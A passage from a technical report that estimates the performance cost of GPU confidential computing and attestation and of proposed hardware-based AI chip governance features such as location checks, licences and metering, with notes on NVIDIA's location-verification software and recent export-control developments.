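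Linux 6.19, released on 8 February 2026, added the common code for phase 1 (Kernel Newbies, *Linux 6.19*, 2026). AMD's code has come further than Intel's. Kardashevskiy submitted AMD's patches (proposed code changes) for phase 2 later in February (*PCI/TSM*, 2026). In late March, Xu submitted 31 patches for TDX Connect, Intel's version of TEE-I/O (*PCI/TSM*, 2026). They cover only link encryption and were meant for Linux 7.1, a target Xu called "quite aggressive".

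The TDX Connect patches missed Linux 7.1. Tng (2026), in *coco/tdx-host*, was still commenting on the same version of the patches on 4 July, more than two months after the first test release of 7.1. They probably missed 7.2 too, since *x86/tdx for 7.2-rc1*, the summary of Intel's TDX changes for that version, doesn't mention TDX Connect. It lists a way to update Intel's TDX software without a reboot as the biggest change. Arm's equivalent, proposed by K.V (2026) in *coco/TSM*, was a request for comments in April and lets a device reach memory only after attestation succeeds.

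One of AMD's patches would stop Linux from forcing accepted devices to use bounce buffers. Williams (2026), in *dma/swiotlb*, had pointed out in late February that the standard lets a device use private and shared memory side by side, but that Linux's code for device access was not ready for this. Asad and Grunseid found that an NVIDIA GPU's data passes through buffers managed by NVIDIA's driver, not Linux's own, so speeding up the GPU would also require NVIDIA to change its driver.

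The public record of that driver is ambiguous. When NVIDIA made confidential mode generally available on a single B200 in August 2025, the release notes described it as "with a Bounce Buffer". NVIDIA's 2026 driver release notes, *Version 595.91.07(Linux)/596.86(Windows)*, include a fix for faulty GPU timers "specifically for bounce-buffer CC modes". The wording suggests NVIDIA also has, or plans, a mode without the buffer, but it doesn't show that customers can use one.

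The 2025 release notes for Hopper servers with Intel processors called for a vendor's modified copy of Linux, so a cloud company could likewise use a modified copy to run TEE-I/O before the official version supports it. If any company does this, it has not published the speed. The paper on GPU performance in Intel's list of TDX documents covers the H100 with bounce buffers. NVIDIA's 2026 benchmark, the source of its 98 percent claim, almost certainly used the bounce buffer too, because its host ran Linux 6.17, which predates the official link encryption code, and NVIDIA names reduced CPU-to-GPU bandwidth as one of the two sources of overhead.

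A useful test would time a kernel launch and a small readback on one Blackwell server with confidential mode off, then with the bounce buffer, then with TEE-I/O. Those timings would settle most of the uncertain rows in the table.

### Traffic between servers

Because confidential mode blocks GPUDirect RDMA, data between servers has to pass through the CPUs at both ends. Asad and Grunseid's account of the buffers implies this sequence in each sending server:

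1. The GPU encrypts the data and writes it into the NVIDIA driver's bounce buffer.
2. The CPU decrypts it into private memory.
3. The CPU encrypts it again for the network, because the host can see whatever the network card sends.
4. The CPU copies it into Linux's own bounce buffer, where the network card picks it up.

The receiving server does the same in reverse. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how much this route reduces performance, and no other published study seems to have done so.

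Suppose each of a server's eight GPUs has a network card that carries 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) per second in each direction. The CPU then has to process 400 gigabytes per second twice on the way out and twice on the way in, or 1,600 gigabytes per second in total. At the 13.9 gigabytes per second that Asad and Grunseid measured for one core, that would occupy roughly 115 cores. The virtual machines in Verma and Drean's tests had 128 virtual CPUs, so a server could not run its network cards at full speed this way and have much CPU time left for anything else.

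Training doesn't use the network at full speed all the time, so its performance loss depends on how long each step takes. Asad and Grunseid trained two models on a server with eight B200s. If many such servers trained copies of either model together, each GPU would hold about 10 gigabytes of gradients at two bytes per gradient, and a ring across the servers would make it send and receive roughly twice that per step. On a B300, one context moves about 11.5 gigabytes per second simultaneously in each direction, and several contexts together move about 20.

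| | 41B dense model | 43B mixture of experts |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential step inside one server | 15.8 s | 2.40 s |
| Exchange between servers, direct access | 0.4 s | 0.4 s |
| Exchange through the CPUs, several contexts | 1.0 s | 1.1 s |
| Exchange through the CPUs, one context | 1.8 s | 1.9 s |
| Further throughput loss | 4 to 8% | 18 to 34% |

These losses would come on top of the 10 to 12 percent that the two models lose inside one server. The estimate assumes that the CPUs keep up and that none of the exchange overlaps with computation. Overlap would reduce the loss, but a job that also splits its layers or experts across servers would exchange data many more times per step and could lose much more. The slower route might still be tolerable for jobs with long steps, though it might greatly slow down those with short steps.

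Serving systems that run prefill and decode on separate GPUs have the same problem when they move a prompt's cache. The earlier estimate of 3 seconds for a 33-gigabyte cache to enter or leave a GPU assumed a single link. A model with 405 billion parameters needs several GPUs, and each could send its own part of the cache. With eight GPUs on each side, the cache would take about 0.4 seconds to leave one set and another 0.4 seconds to enter the other, compared with less than 0.1 seconds for the whole transfer by direct access. That delay is still much shorter than the 26 seconds needed to process such a document from scratch, so separating prefill from decode could still be worthwhile for long prompts.

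Asad and Grunseid expect TDISP to restore direct access once the GPU and the network card both support it, since both devices would then belong to the same trusted area. They present this as a future direction because the necessary hardware and driver support was "not yet shipping" for their system in June 2026. PCIe link encryption also stops at the network card, so the card or some other hardware would have to encrypt the traffic between servers at full speed.

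### Seventy-two GPUs in one trusted area

Vera Rubin NVL72, NVIDIA's rack-scale successor to Blackwell, avoids part of this problem by enlarging the trusted area. On its product page, NVIDIA describes a single security domain that covers 72 Rubin GPUs, 36 Vera CPUs and the connections between them. A confidential group on Blackwell has at most eight GPUs. Groups of up to 72 GPUs could therefore exchange gradients and caches over NVLink without going through a CPU. Larger training runs would still have to send data between racks.

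NVIDIA claims "near-unencrypted performance" for the rack but gives no figure. The product page refers readers to the company's benchmark, which covers one server with eight B300s, and the independent measurements described so far were all made on Hopper and Blackwell chips, so none of them test the claim.

According to the same page, Hopper and Blackwell also run at near-native speed without code changes, though results depend on the workload and configuration. Unmodified engines on Blackwell often fell well short of near-native speed, so it seems sensible to treat the Rubin claim as a best case until someone publishes a paired comparison.

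Blackwell's results are a poor guide to Rubin's, partly because of how Rubin's CPU and GPU are connected. NVIDIA credits part of Rubin's speed to NVLink-C2C, its direct link between the two chips, so the measured PCIe speeds may not apply.

The second is the size of the group. A ring all-reduce takes 142 steps over 72 GPUs, compared with 14 over 8, so with encrypted links each GPU would perform 284 cryptographic operations instead of 28. NVIDIA would probably use a better arrangement than one long ring. The gain would be largest if the switches could add up partial results again, which would be possible if the security domain includes switches that handle plaintext, as it does on Hopper. The product page says only that the domain includes "interconnects", which could mean either trusted switches or encrypted links. Timing an all-reduce on 8, 36 and 72 GPUs with the mode off and on would show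 how the delay grows.

### Accelerators from other makers

Evidence about other makers is thin. In September 2025, *Confidential LLM Inference* described NVIDIA's trusted execution environment as the only one for accelerators that was entering use on a large scale, and at that time only Microsoft's and Google's clouds offered the H100 with confidential mode in production. That is a year-old statement about adoption, and it doesn't show that other chips lack such a mode. But none of the benchmark studies discussed so far gives an overhead figure for AMD's Instinct GPUs, Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips or any Chinese accelerator. (SEV-TIO belongs to AMD's CPUs, so its progress in Linux reveals nothing about the speed of AMD's GPUs.)

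NVIDIA's percentages are not a reliable guide to these chips, because the loss depends on details that differ between makers. The most important detail is probably whether the links between chips have their own encryption hardware. When Lee and colleagues imitated that encryption in software on the GPU's cores, training on four GPUs lost 88 percent of its throughput on average. A maker without such hardware could leave the links unencrypted inside one trusted group, as Hopper does, but someone with physical access to the server could then read the traffic.

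TDISP may matter more to these makers than to NVIDIA, which has already written its own encrypted path through the bounce buffer. Kardashevskiy describes the Linux code as a joint effort with Intel, Arm and the developers of RISC-V, an open processor design. An accelerator that implements the device side of the standard could use that code with any of these processors. Its maker would still need a driver and a way to sign attestation reports, but could skip much of the work on software encryption.

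Some information is available for the Chinese market because some of the chips sold there are NVIDIA's. The 2025 release notes list firmware that enables confidential mode on the H800 and the H20, two Hopper chips that NVIDIA made for China under American export rules. No one has published measurements of their overhead either, but they share Hopper's design, so the H100 results are a reasonable first guess. The H20 has much less computing power than the H100, so steps limited by arithmetic would take longer, and a fixed delay should make up a smaller share of the total time.

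## How long attestation takes and how often it could be repeated

A governance feature that required a chip to prove its identity or settings repeatedly would rely on attestation, not encrypted traffic. The slowdown would depend on how long each check interrupts the chip's work and how often checks run. The interval is a policy choice, but the length of the interruption depends on the hardware, and almost nobody has measured it.

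### The steps of one check

Gu and colleagues traced the process on an H100 by intercepting calls in NVIDIA's driver and its attestation software. Together with the vendors' own descriptions, their account gives this sequence:

1. During manufacturing, NVIDIA burns a private key into each GPU and issues a certificate for it. Software, firmware and the host never see this key.
2. When the GPU starts, it loads only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. It mixes its fused secret with hashes of that firmware to derive a second key, the attestation key, and certifies it with the fused key. A GPU with different firmware would end up with a different attestation key.
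3. The driver and the GPU agree on their session keys. An H100 uses 44 of them, 32 for the copy engines.
4. The verifier, a program that judges the evidence, collects five certificates that link the attestation key to NVIDIA. Two come from the GPU and three from the driver. The verifier replaces the top one with its own copy, in case someone has tampered with the driver, and asks an NVIDIA online service whether any certificate has been revoked.
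5. The verifier sends the GPU a fresh random number, called a nonce. The GPU includes it in a report and signs the report with the attestation key. An old report would contain the wrong number, so an attacker can't replay one.
6. The report contains 64 records, each with a hash of a component such as firmware or a configuration. The verifier downloads NVIDIA's reference files for the driver and firmware versions named in the report, checks the files' own signatures and compares the hashes. A single mismatch fails the check.
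7. The CPU reports on the virtual machine. On an Intel processor, the machine first obtains a local report that only the same computer can check, and then a separate program outside the virtual machine signs it for outsiders. NVIDIA's remote service accepts the CPU's and GPU's evidence together, and so does Intel's own service, according to Intel (2026).
8. A key broker, a server that holds secrets such as the key to encrypted model weights, releases them only if the checks pass. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes this arrangement. Software in the virtual machine then puts the GPU into a "ready" state, and CUDA programs can run.

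The CPU's report is needed because a genuine GPU could probably pass steps 4 to 6 even if it were attached to a virtual machine that the host can read.

The GPU itself seems not to check that attestation succeeded before the virtual machine sets it to "ready". CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), a security company's study of H100s on Google Cloud, found that the virtual machine had to set this state after every reboot and that the attestation report did not reflect it. Gu and colleagues describe setting it as the user's choice. This is adequate for customers protecting their own data, who have no reason to skip the check. An owner trying to evade a governance rule would have a reason, so the rule would need to withhold something the owner needs until attestation succeeds, as the key broker does.

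### The few published timings

Published measurements of attestation time are scarce. Asad and Grunseid excluded attestation and the start-up of the confidential virtual machine from their Blackwell study. NVIDIA calls attestation "typically a one-time startup event" that adds no delay to individual requests, but gives no duration.

*EnclaveX* reports what seems to be the only published time for attesting a CPU and GPU together. (Two of its four authors work at Scontain, whose software the system uses.) On a server with Intel TDX and one H200, attestation took an average of 1.16 seconds over 100 runs, with a standard deviation of 0.03 seconds. This covers the time from when the virtual machine began collecting evidence until it received the verdict.

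The 1.16 seconds is closer to a minimum than to a typical time for a remote check, because the setup left out several things that would slow a real one. The verifier ran on the same server, so there was no network delay, and Intel's certificates were already in a local cache. The processors were pre-production parts that Intel's verification library could not check, so the researchers skipped that check. They also skipped any GPU measurements that their verifier didn't recognize.

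Other studies timed only the CPU's part:

| What the researchers timed | System | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Whole check, local verifier | Intel TDX and one H200 | 1.16 s |
| CPU attestation | Intel TDX on Google Cloud | 0.05 s |
| CPU attestation | Intel TDX on the researchers' own server | 1.1 s |
| One CPU report | AMD SEV-SNP | 0.0044 s |
| Ten CPU reports requested at once | AMD SEV-SNP | 0.044 s for the last |

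The two middle rows come from *Proof of Cloud* (2025), which repeated each test 500 times and attributes the 22-fold difference to how the hosts were configured, perhaps to caching. The AMD figures come from *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) and cover only creating a report, not verifying it. The processor creates these reports one at a time, so requests queue up.

These figures don't show how much of the 1.16 seconds the GPU took. If the *EnclaveX* server was as slow as the one in *Proof of Cloud*, the CPU took nearly all of it, but if it was as fast as Google's, the GPU took more than a second. Timing each step separately would show which is right, and the software to do that is already public.

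Nobody seems to have published an attestation time for NVIDIA's remote service or for a server with eight GPUs. A remote check adds several network round trips to check the certificates and fetch the reference files. Ten such requests in sequence, at a tenth of a second each, would add one second. Repeating the whole local check for each of eight GPUs would take 9.3 seconds, which is probably an overestimate because the CPU needs to report only once and the GPUs could prepare their reports in parallel. Ten seconds is therefore a cautious assumption for a whole server.

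### Starting a confidential server

Even a ten-second check would be a small part of starting a confidential server. On an eight-GPU B300 server, the host must first activate a partition by setting up the NVLink switches for one customer's group of GPUs. Activating or deactivating a partition took 10 to 20 seconds on Yin and Wang's machine.

The virtual machine then has to boot, and the model has to load, which took between 8 and 287 seconds in Yin and Wang's tests. If the GPU was not already in confidential mode, it also needs a reset for the setting to take effect. CENSUS needed about 20 minutes to provision its Google Cloud machine, but that included installing drivers and libraries at first boot, which an ordinary machine would need too.

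Operators can spread these delays over weeks of use. They would matter more if a governance rule required a restart or a failed check shut the machine down.

### The arithmetic of repetition

Suppose a check stops a chip for s seconds, and a new check begins every T seconds. The chip then loses this share of its time:

loss = s / T

A ten-second stop costs 0.01 percent if it happens daily, 0.28 percent if hourly and 17 percent if every minute.

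The loss can be much larger when chips work together. In synchronized training, a chip that stops soon forces the others to wait for it. If N chips stop at different times and no two stops overlap, the job loses N × s/T, which is N times as much as one chip alone. Some overlap is likely if each chip's check comes at a random time. At any moment, each chip is running with probability 1 − s/T, and the job advances only if all of them are running, so

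loss = 1 − (1 − s/T)<sup>N</sup>

The table gives results for two lengths of stop, the 1.16 seconds from *EnclaveX* and the assumed 10 seconds.

| Stop | Repeated | 1 chip | 8 chips | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.16 s | Daily | 0.001% | 0.01% | 1.3% | 13% |
| 1.16 s | Hourly | 0.03% | 0.26% | 28% | 96% |
| 1.16 s | Every minute | 1.9% | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 s | Daily | 0.01% | 0.09% | 11% | 69% |
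| 10 s | Hourly | 0.28% | 2.2% | 94% | 100% |
| 10 s | Every minute | 17% | 77% | 100% | 100% |

The large numbers on the right are for a badly designed system. If all the chips ran their checks at the same moment, the loss would fall to the value in the first column, however many chips there were. The verifier would then receive thousands of reports at once, but it could check them over the following minutes, since the chips need to stop only while they produce their reports. Simultaneous checks could still surprise the owner, because the verifier can choose when to send all the chips their random numbers.

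The formula also overstates the loss for jobs with long steps. Two chips that stop at different times within the same step may delay it only once, because chips wait for one another only when they exchange results. Chips that serve separate customers don't wait for one another, so each loses s/T. The second column applies to a model split across eight GPUs.

At least one network already repeats attestation. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes Targon, where hardware providers run confidential virtual machines with NVIDIA GPUs for other people. Each machine attests when it boots and again about every 72 minutes, because a check made only at boot could become outdated. At that interval, pausing work for 1.16 seconds per check would take up 0.03 percent of running time, and pausing for 10 seconds would take up 0.23 percent.

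Requiring a restart would take longer. Activating a partition, attesting and loading a model takes about 308 seconds (0.36 percent of a day) with the slowest loader and about 20 seconds (0.02 percent) with the fastest. Neither figure includes the virtual machine's boot time.

The opposite extreme is to attest every answer a model gives. *Laminator* (2024), a system for producing verifiable statements about machine-learning models, tested this on very small models and found that it added 39 to 3,955 percent to computing time, equivalent to a throughput loss of 28 to 98 percent. On AMD's processors, such a scheme would also be limited by the queue for reports, which allows about 230 a second.

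*Laminator* describes a faster method, in which the program creates a signing key when it starts, attests that key once and then signs each answer with it in software. A governance feature could use this method for frequent messages and keep full attestation for occasional ones. Later full attestations could also be faster than the first, because the verifier can keep the reference files and the attestation key doesn't change until the GPU restarts. Revocation checks would still need fresh responses.

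### Whether a check stops the GPU at all

These losses apply in full only if a GPU stops computing while it attests. No published measurement shows whether it does, but the known details of its design suggest that it mostly keeps computing.

According to Gu and colleagues, a small security processor on the GPU produces the attestation report. An NVIDIA talk and NVIDIA's patents differ on which processor does this (it is SEC2 in the patents), but neither candidate is among the cores that run AI models. The CPU or a remote server checks certificates and compares hashes. A kernel already running on the GPU should therefore be able to continue during attestation.

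A check might still cause some interference. SEC2 also verifies signed commands when programs set up secure channels and wipes GPU memory after use, so either task might have to wait while SEC2 signs a report. On the CPU, the thread that requests a report waits for it, which would hold up an inference engine if its scheduler made the request. Making the request from a separate thread should avoid that, much as the worker thread did for token readback.

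NVIDIA's statement that attestation adds no delay to requests refers to a check that finishes before the first request arrives, so it doesn't show whether repeating attestation would slow a running workload. Targon's machines are a more relevant example because they attest again while in service, but the paper describes the process without reporting its effect on their workloads.

An experiment could show in an afternoon whether the GPU stops working during a check. Yin and Wang's seven-second chain of matrix multiplications would suit the test because it needs only one command. Requesting a report during the run would lengthen it by about a second if the GPU stopped for the whole check, and by almost nothing if only the security processor was busy. Repeating the test with thousands of short kernels would show whether the check interferes with launches. If the chain takes the same time with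 and without the report, then s is close to zero, and even a check every minute would slow the GPU very little.

### What a report leaves out

A successful check shows that a genuine GPU, running known firmware with known settings, responded to one particular request. A governance feature might also need information that the check does not provide, such as what the chip has been computing.

The GPU's measurements cover its firmware and configuration, so two GPUs that ran different jobs can return the same hashes. The CPU's report is limited in a similar way. *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads*, from Asad and Grunseid's company, Confidential AI, explains that a report normally covers only what the processor measured when the virtual machine started. The company runs many customer programs on each virtual machine, and two different programs there produce the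 same attestation.

Extra software can narrow this gap. *EnclaveX* adds a module to the virtual machine's operating system that hashes the running application and signs the result. The module added 0.015 seconds to the check. (The reported standard deviation of 0.1508 seconds is impossible for 100 positive times with that average, so the unit should probably be milliseconds.) Intel's processors also have registers that software can extend while the machine is running, so later reports reflect each addition. These registers could support a log of past workloads, but the log would contain only the events that the software recorded. A verifier would also have to attest that software and be sure that every job went through it.

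An attestation report also doesn't show where the chip is. *Proof of Cloud* tries to prove which data centre a virtual machine runs in by comparing Intel's measurements with those from a TPM, a separate security module on the machine. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) describes a method for rented GPUs whose users can't access the vendor's attestation. A small program measures how long different parts of the GPU take to reach different regions of its memory, which gives each chip a stable fingerprint. Network evidence adds a rough location. Targon requires later checks to come from the same internet address as the first, but an owner who moved a machine might be able to route its traffic through the old address.

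On servers with several GPUs, customers also can't fully verify the connections between the chips. Yin and Wang found that a customer on a B300 server can verify the virtual machine and each GPU's report and confidential mode, and can see whether the NVLink connections are healthy. The customer can't verify the host program that configures the switches or the routing tables that determine where the GPUs' traffic can go. A customer with one GPU doesn't depend on either. For a governance feature that limits how many chips can work together, the routing tables may be the most important evidence.

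Attestation for the switches is still being developed. Confident Security's *Open-Sourcing go-nvtrust*, a forum post by a company that sells private AI inference, presents a library that collects evidence from NVIDIA's LS10 switches and sends it to NVIDIA's remote service for checking. The B300 server that Yin and Wang used has a different switch chip, the QM3. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* covers the newer NVLink 6 switch, which can prove its identity and the state of its firmware. Proof that a switch runs genuine firmware would not by itself show how the host had set the switch's routes. Yin and Wang suggest moving the configuration program into a virtual machine that supports attestation and having it sign the routes.

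People can also easily read too much into an attestation report. For example, the paper on Targon treats NVIDIA's signed report as confirmation that the GPUs' memory is encrypted, although Hopper GPUs probably protect their memory only with a firewall.

An operator can always cut the power or the network connection, so a verifier that receives no answer can't tell whether the server is broken or the operator is refusing to respond. The rules for the feature would have to set how long a chip may go without responding and what happens after that.

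## What always-on governance features would ask of the hardware

Researchers have proposed several features that would build on attestation to show where a chip is, what it has computed or whether it still has permission to run. Nobody seems to have published a measured overhead for any of them on a working AI chip. The overhead of confidential mode is the nearest stand-in, but its usefulness varies by feature. A location check sends very little data, whereas recording a training run may require copying a whole model out of GPU memory.

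### From saved weights to a processor that approves work

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way for governments to verify that large training runs follow agreed rules. Firmware on each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in its memory. The owner would keep records showing how training produced those weights, and governments would track the supply of chips so that nobody could gather a large number in secret. The scheme exempts consumer devices and aims to keep models and data confidential. Its overhead depends on how often the chips save snapshots, since they work normally in between.

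In January 2024, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Secure, Governable Chips*. The paper introduced the term "on-chip governance mechanisms" for secure features built into chips or related hardware, and suggested that regulators could change export rules with a software update. Researchers at RAND, another policy institute, worked on similar mechanisms that year, including limits on how many chips can work together.

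*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (April 2024) describes offline licensing, in which a chip stops working unless it holds an up-to-date licence from a regulator. According to the paper, a firmware update could add this to existing chips within a year if they already have some fairly common security features. The effect on performance depends on where in the chip the licence check runs.

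Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would go further. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) describes a processor on the device that checks whether a computation complies with a set of rules, such as a limit on its type or size. Regulators could change the rules without changing the hardware, and bypassing the check, even by physical tampering, would permanently disable the device. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) develops the idea. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) applies it to agreements between countries, with the processor making verifiable claims about what the chip has done and will do.

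*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting thousands of small security blocks into future chips, with each block checking separately for current permission to run. It argues that a single firmware check gives a skilled physical attacker a single target.

These designs put the check progressively closer to the computation, where it could start to slow the work. A processor that signs a record after a job finishes doesn't delay the job, but one that has to approve every kernel before it starts is on the same path as confidential mode's protected launches, which reduced a small model's throughput on a B200 by up to a third.

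### What each feature touches

The table lists six features with the closest measurement for each. The frequencies for the identity check are NVIDIA's. The other frequencies are plausible values, not fixed parts of the proposals.

| Feature | What runs | How often | Path | Closest measurement | Not measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and firmware check | The chip signs a report and a remote service checks it | Daily by default, every 5 minutes at most | Control commands | 1.16 s for an Intel CPU and an H200 together | Whether the GPU's cores pause |
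| Location by timed replies | The chip signs a fresh number while a server times the answer | Minutes to hours | Control commands, then the network | 4.4 ms for one AMD CPU report | How long a GPU takes to reply, and how much that varies |
| Licence renewal | The chip checks a licence's signature and expiry | Daily to monthly | Control commands, or none if blocks inside the chip do the checking | 12 µs added to each kernel launch on a B200, if firmware checked every launch | Chip area, power and failed renewals |
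| Compute metering | Counters add up work and the chip signs the total | Counting all the time, reporting hourly or daily | None for counting, control commands for reports | None | Counters that the owner cannot alter |
| Signed training records | The chip copies or hashes the weights | Hourly or less often | PCIe for copies, none for hashes | Copies at 10 to 52 GB/s on a B200 | Hashing, and repeating training steps for an inspector |
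| Bandwidth limits outside a fixed group | Links or switches slow or refuse outside traffic | All the time | NVLink, PCIe and the network | All-reduce 15.7% slower among four confidential B200s | The limiter itself |

### Identity, location and licences

Estimating the demands of the identity check takes the least guesswork because NVIDIA already sells chips that perform it. Fleet Intelligence, the company's monitoring service for data centres, requests an attestation report from each GPU every 24 hours by default, according to NVIDIA's *Configuration* page, and owners can shorten the interval to five minutes. Even at that interval, pausing the chip for 1.16 seconds per check would take up only 0.4 percent of its time.

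According to NVIDIA's installation instructions, this attestation applies to servers that are not in confidential mode. An owner can therefore prove a GPU's identity every day without the performance losses measured in the serving and training benchmarks.

Location is harder. A server sends the chip a random number and times the signed reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so if the reply takes R seconds and the chip spends p of them on signing, the chip can be no farther away than

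d = 200,000 × (R − p) / 2 kilometres

Each millisecond of round-trip travel time corresponds to 100 kilometres between the verifier and the chip. The owner can make the chip look farther away by delaying a reply, but can't make it look nearer. Network congestion also delays replies, so a verifier would send the chip several numbers and use the fastest reply.

It is hard to verify a GPU's location from its response time because the time attestation itself takes varies. Suppose a smuggler leaves a small computer in Singapore that forwards each number the verifier sends to a GPU in Hong Kong, some 2,600 kilometres away, and returns the GPU's signature. The detour adds at least 26 milliseconds. The full check of a CPU and an H200 took 1.16 seconds, with a standard deviation of 30 milliseconds, so the detour would be within the ordinary variation of a single check. Averaging a hundred checks would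 reduce that variation to 3 milliseconds. But the verifier would also have to know how long the same machine takes without a detour, and CPU attestation alone took 22 times as long on one Intel host as on another.

A faster reply avoids the problem. With *Laminator*'s method of attesting a signing key once, the chip should be able to answer each number in well under a millisecond. The key has to stay inside the GPU's security hardware or a confidential virtual machine, because an owner who could copy it out of ordinary memory could use the copy in the approved country. The effect on performance would be tiny, since even stopping the whole chip for 4.4 milliseconds every minute would take 0.007 percent of its time. The precision of a location check depends on how consistent the security processor's reply times are, and nobody has published that figure.

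Licence renewal could slow a chip very little or quite a lot, depending on how often the chip checks its licence. Checking one signature a day takes negligible time. If firmware checked the licence before every kernel launch and added as much delay as confidential mode, a small model could lose about a third of its throughput. A designer would avoid this by checking on a timer. In the embedded off-switch design, the blocks could check their permission in parallel with the arithmetic, so the overhead would mostly be chip area and power.

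To enforce a licence's expiry, the chip also needs a clock that the owner can't turn back if the licence expires on a date, or a trustworthy meter if it expires after a certain amount of work.

Failed renewals may reduce performance more than the checks themselves. If one renewal in 100,000 failed and each chip renewed daily, a training run on 10,000 chips would lose a chip every ten days on average and would stop until somebody replaced or relicensed that chip. Renewing well before the old licence expires would leave time to retry and prevent most of these stops.

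### Metering, training records and closed groups

GPUs already count much of their own activity. NVIDIA's monitoring agent sends readings once a minute, and NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale* lists clock speeds, memory use and signs of throttling among them. NVIDIA calls the agent "low-footprint" but gives no measurement to support this. The description is probably fair, because reading a few counters a minute takes far less work than copying tokens back to the CPU dozens of times a second.

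An owner who wants to mislead a regulator could falsify these readings, because the agent runs on the server's CPU under the owner's control. A governance meter would have to keep its totals in the chip and sign them there. It would also have to count the right thing. Busy time is easier to count than arithmetic operations, but a GPU can look busy while it waits for another GPU.

Metering is also in tension with confidentiality, which is why NVIDIA limits GPU tracing in confidential mode. A signed daily total would reveal far less than a trace of individual kernels, so metering and confidentiality are compatible if the regulator accepts coarse figures.

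Signed records of training runs require moving much more data. Asad and Grunseid trained a dense model with 41 billion parameters on eight B200s. At two bytes per parameter, each GPU holds about 10 gigabytes of weights. Copying them to the CPU would take 0.2 seconds at the normal speed of 51.6 gigabytes per second, or 1 second at the confidential speed of 10.2. Doing this once an hour would take at most 0.03 percent of the running time. Doing it after each 15.8-second step would take 6 percent in confidential mode. If the GPU had 10 gigabytes of memory free, it could shorten the pause by copying the weights there first and sending them to the CPU while it works.

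Storage would become a problem sooner than lost time. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes, so hourly snapshots of a 90-day run would fill 4.3 petabytes. The chip could instead sign a hash, a short fingerprint of the weights, and leave the owner to keep the files. Training jobs already save checkpoints, so the owner might need little extra storage. Hashing on the GPU's ordinary cores could be slow for the same reason as Lee and colleagues' authentication tags, but nobody has timed it for this purpose.

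The inspection itself may add the most overhead. Shavit builds on Proof-of-Learning, a method in which a verifier repeats selected training steps and compares the results with the record. Repeating 1 percent of the steps takes 1 percent as much computing as the original run. The results also have to match closely enough to rule out fraud, but GPUs can give slightly different results each time because they add numbers in a different order. Settings that force a fixed order can slow training. If a rule required them, that slowdown would last for the whole run, unlike the one from a snapshot, and no benchmark of confidential mode measures it.

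A limit on bandwidth outside a fixed group of chips is different because it is meant to slow some workloads down. It would let a customer use, say, eight chips together at full speed but make it impractical to join thousands into one training run. Confidential mode has a similar effect by accident, because GPUs in one virtual machine share fast NVLink connections but communicate outside it only through encrypted copies to the CPU.

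If many eight-GPU servers trained copies of the 41-billion-parameter model together, each GPU would exchange about 20 gigabytes with other servers per step. Limiting that traffic to 0.1 gigabytes per second per GPU would make the exchange take 200 seconds, and the job would lose 93 percent of its throughput. But an owner who found a way to train with one such exchange per hundred steps would lose only 11 percent, so the limit would have to be even lower to stop that owner.

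The limit would barely affect ordinary serving, since the fastest small model in the B200 tests produced 11,137 tokens per second, or tens of kilobytes per second. But it would slow a service that processes prompts on one server and generates answers on another. Transferring a 33-gigabyte cache spread over eight GPUs would take 41 seconds, longer than the 26 seconds needed to process the document again.

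The limiter's overhead depends on its design. Fixed routes in the NVSwitch chips could let messages inside the group travel at normal speed, whereas making each chip authenticate every message from its group might cause losses similar to those of NVLink encryption. Fixed routes look faster, but a customer on a B300 server currently has no way to verify them, and neither would a regulator.

### NVIDIA's location software

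NVIDIA has moved from opposing some of these ideas to requiring one of them. In August 2025 it insisted that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips*, 2025). That December it had working location software, according to Reuters' *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025). Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running* described the software as optional for customers to install, starting with Blackwell.

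The software estimates location from the delay in communicating with NVIDIA's servers. Chinascope, a site that covers China, reported that this is about as accurate as ordinary internet location services and that the servers can't write back to the chips. The agent also collects each server's public internet address and each GPU's serial number. If the owner routes the agent's traffic through a proxy, which the settings allow, NVIDIA's servers may receive the proxy's address instead.

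On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA made the service, by then free and generally available, compulsory for neocloud providers (newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States, as Martin (2026) reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. They will have to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the US Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*. The system covers more than 100,000 GPUs, and NVIDIA will also inspect some sites in person. The company has not disclosed any penalties, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

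The same settings page lets the owner turn off attestation or all the monitoring components, so the scheme relies heavily on the owner's cooperation. These options are sensible for an operator monitoring its own machines, which is what NVIDIA built the service for. Under the new requirement, if a server stopped reporting, someone would have to ask why or visit the site.

The gap is larger for older chips. Fleet Intelligence runs on Hopper GPUs but doesn't attest them, so its data from an H200 carries no proof signed by the hardware. In December 2025, the US government agreed to let NVIDIA sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that NVIDIA has since halted those shipments. If shipments resume, the chips that worry Congress most would have the weaker check.

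### The Chip Security Act

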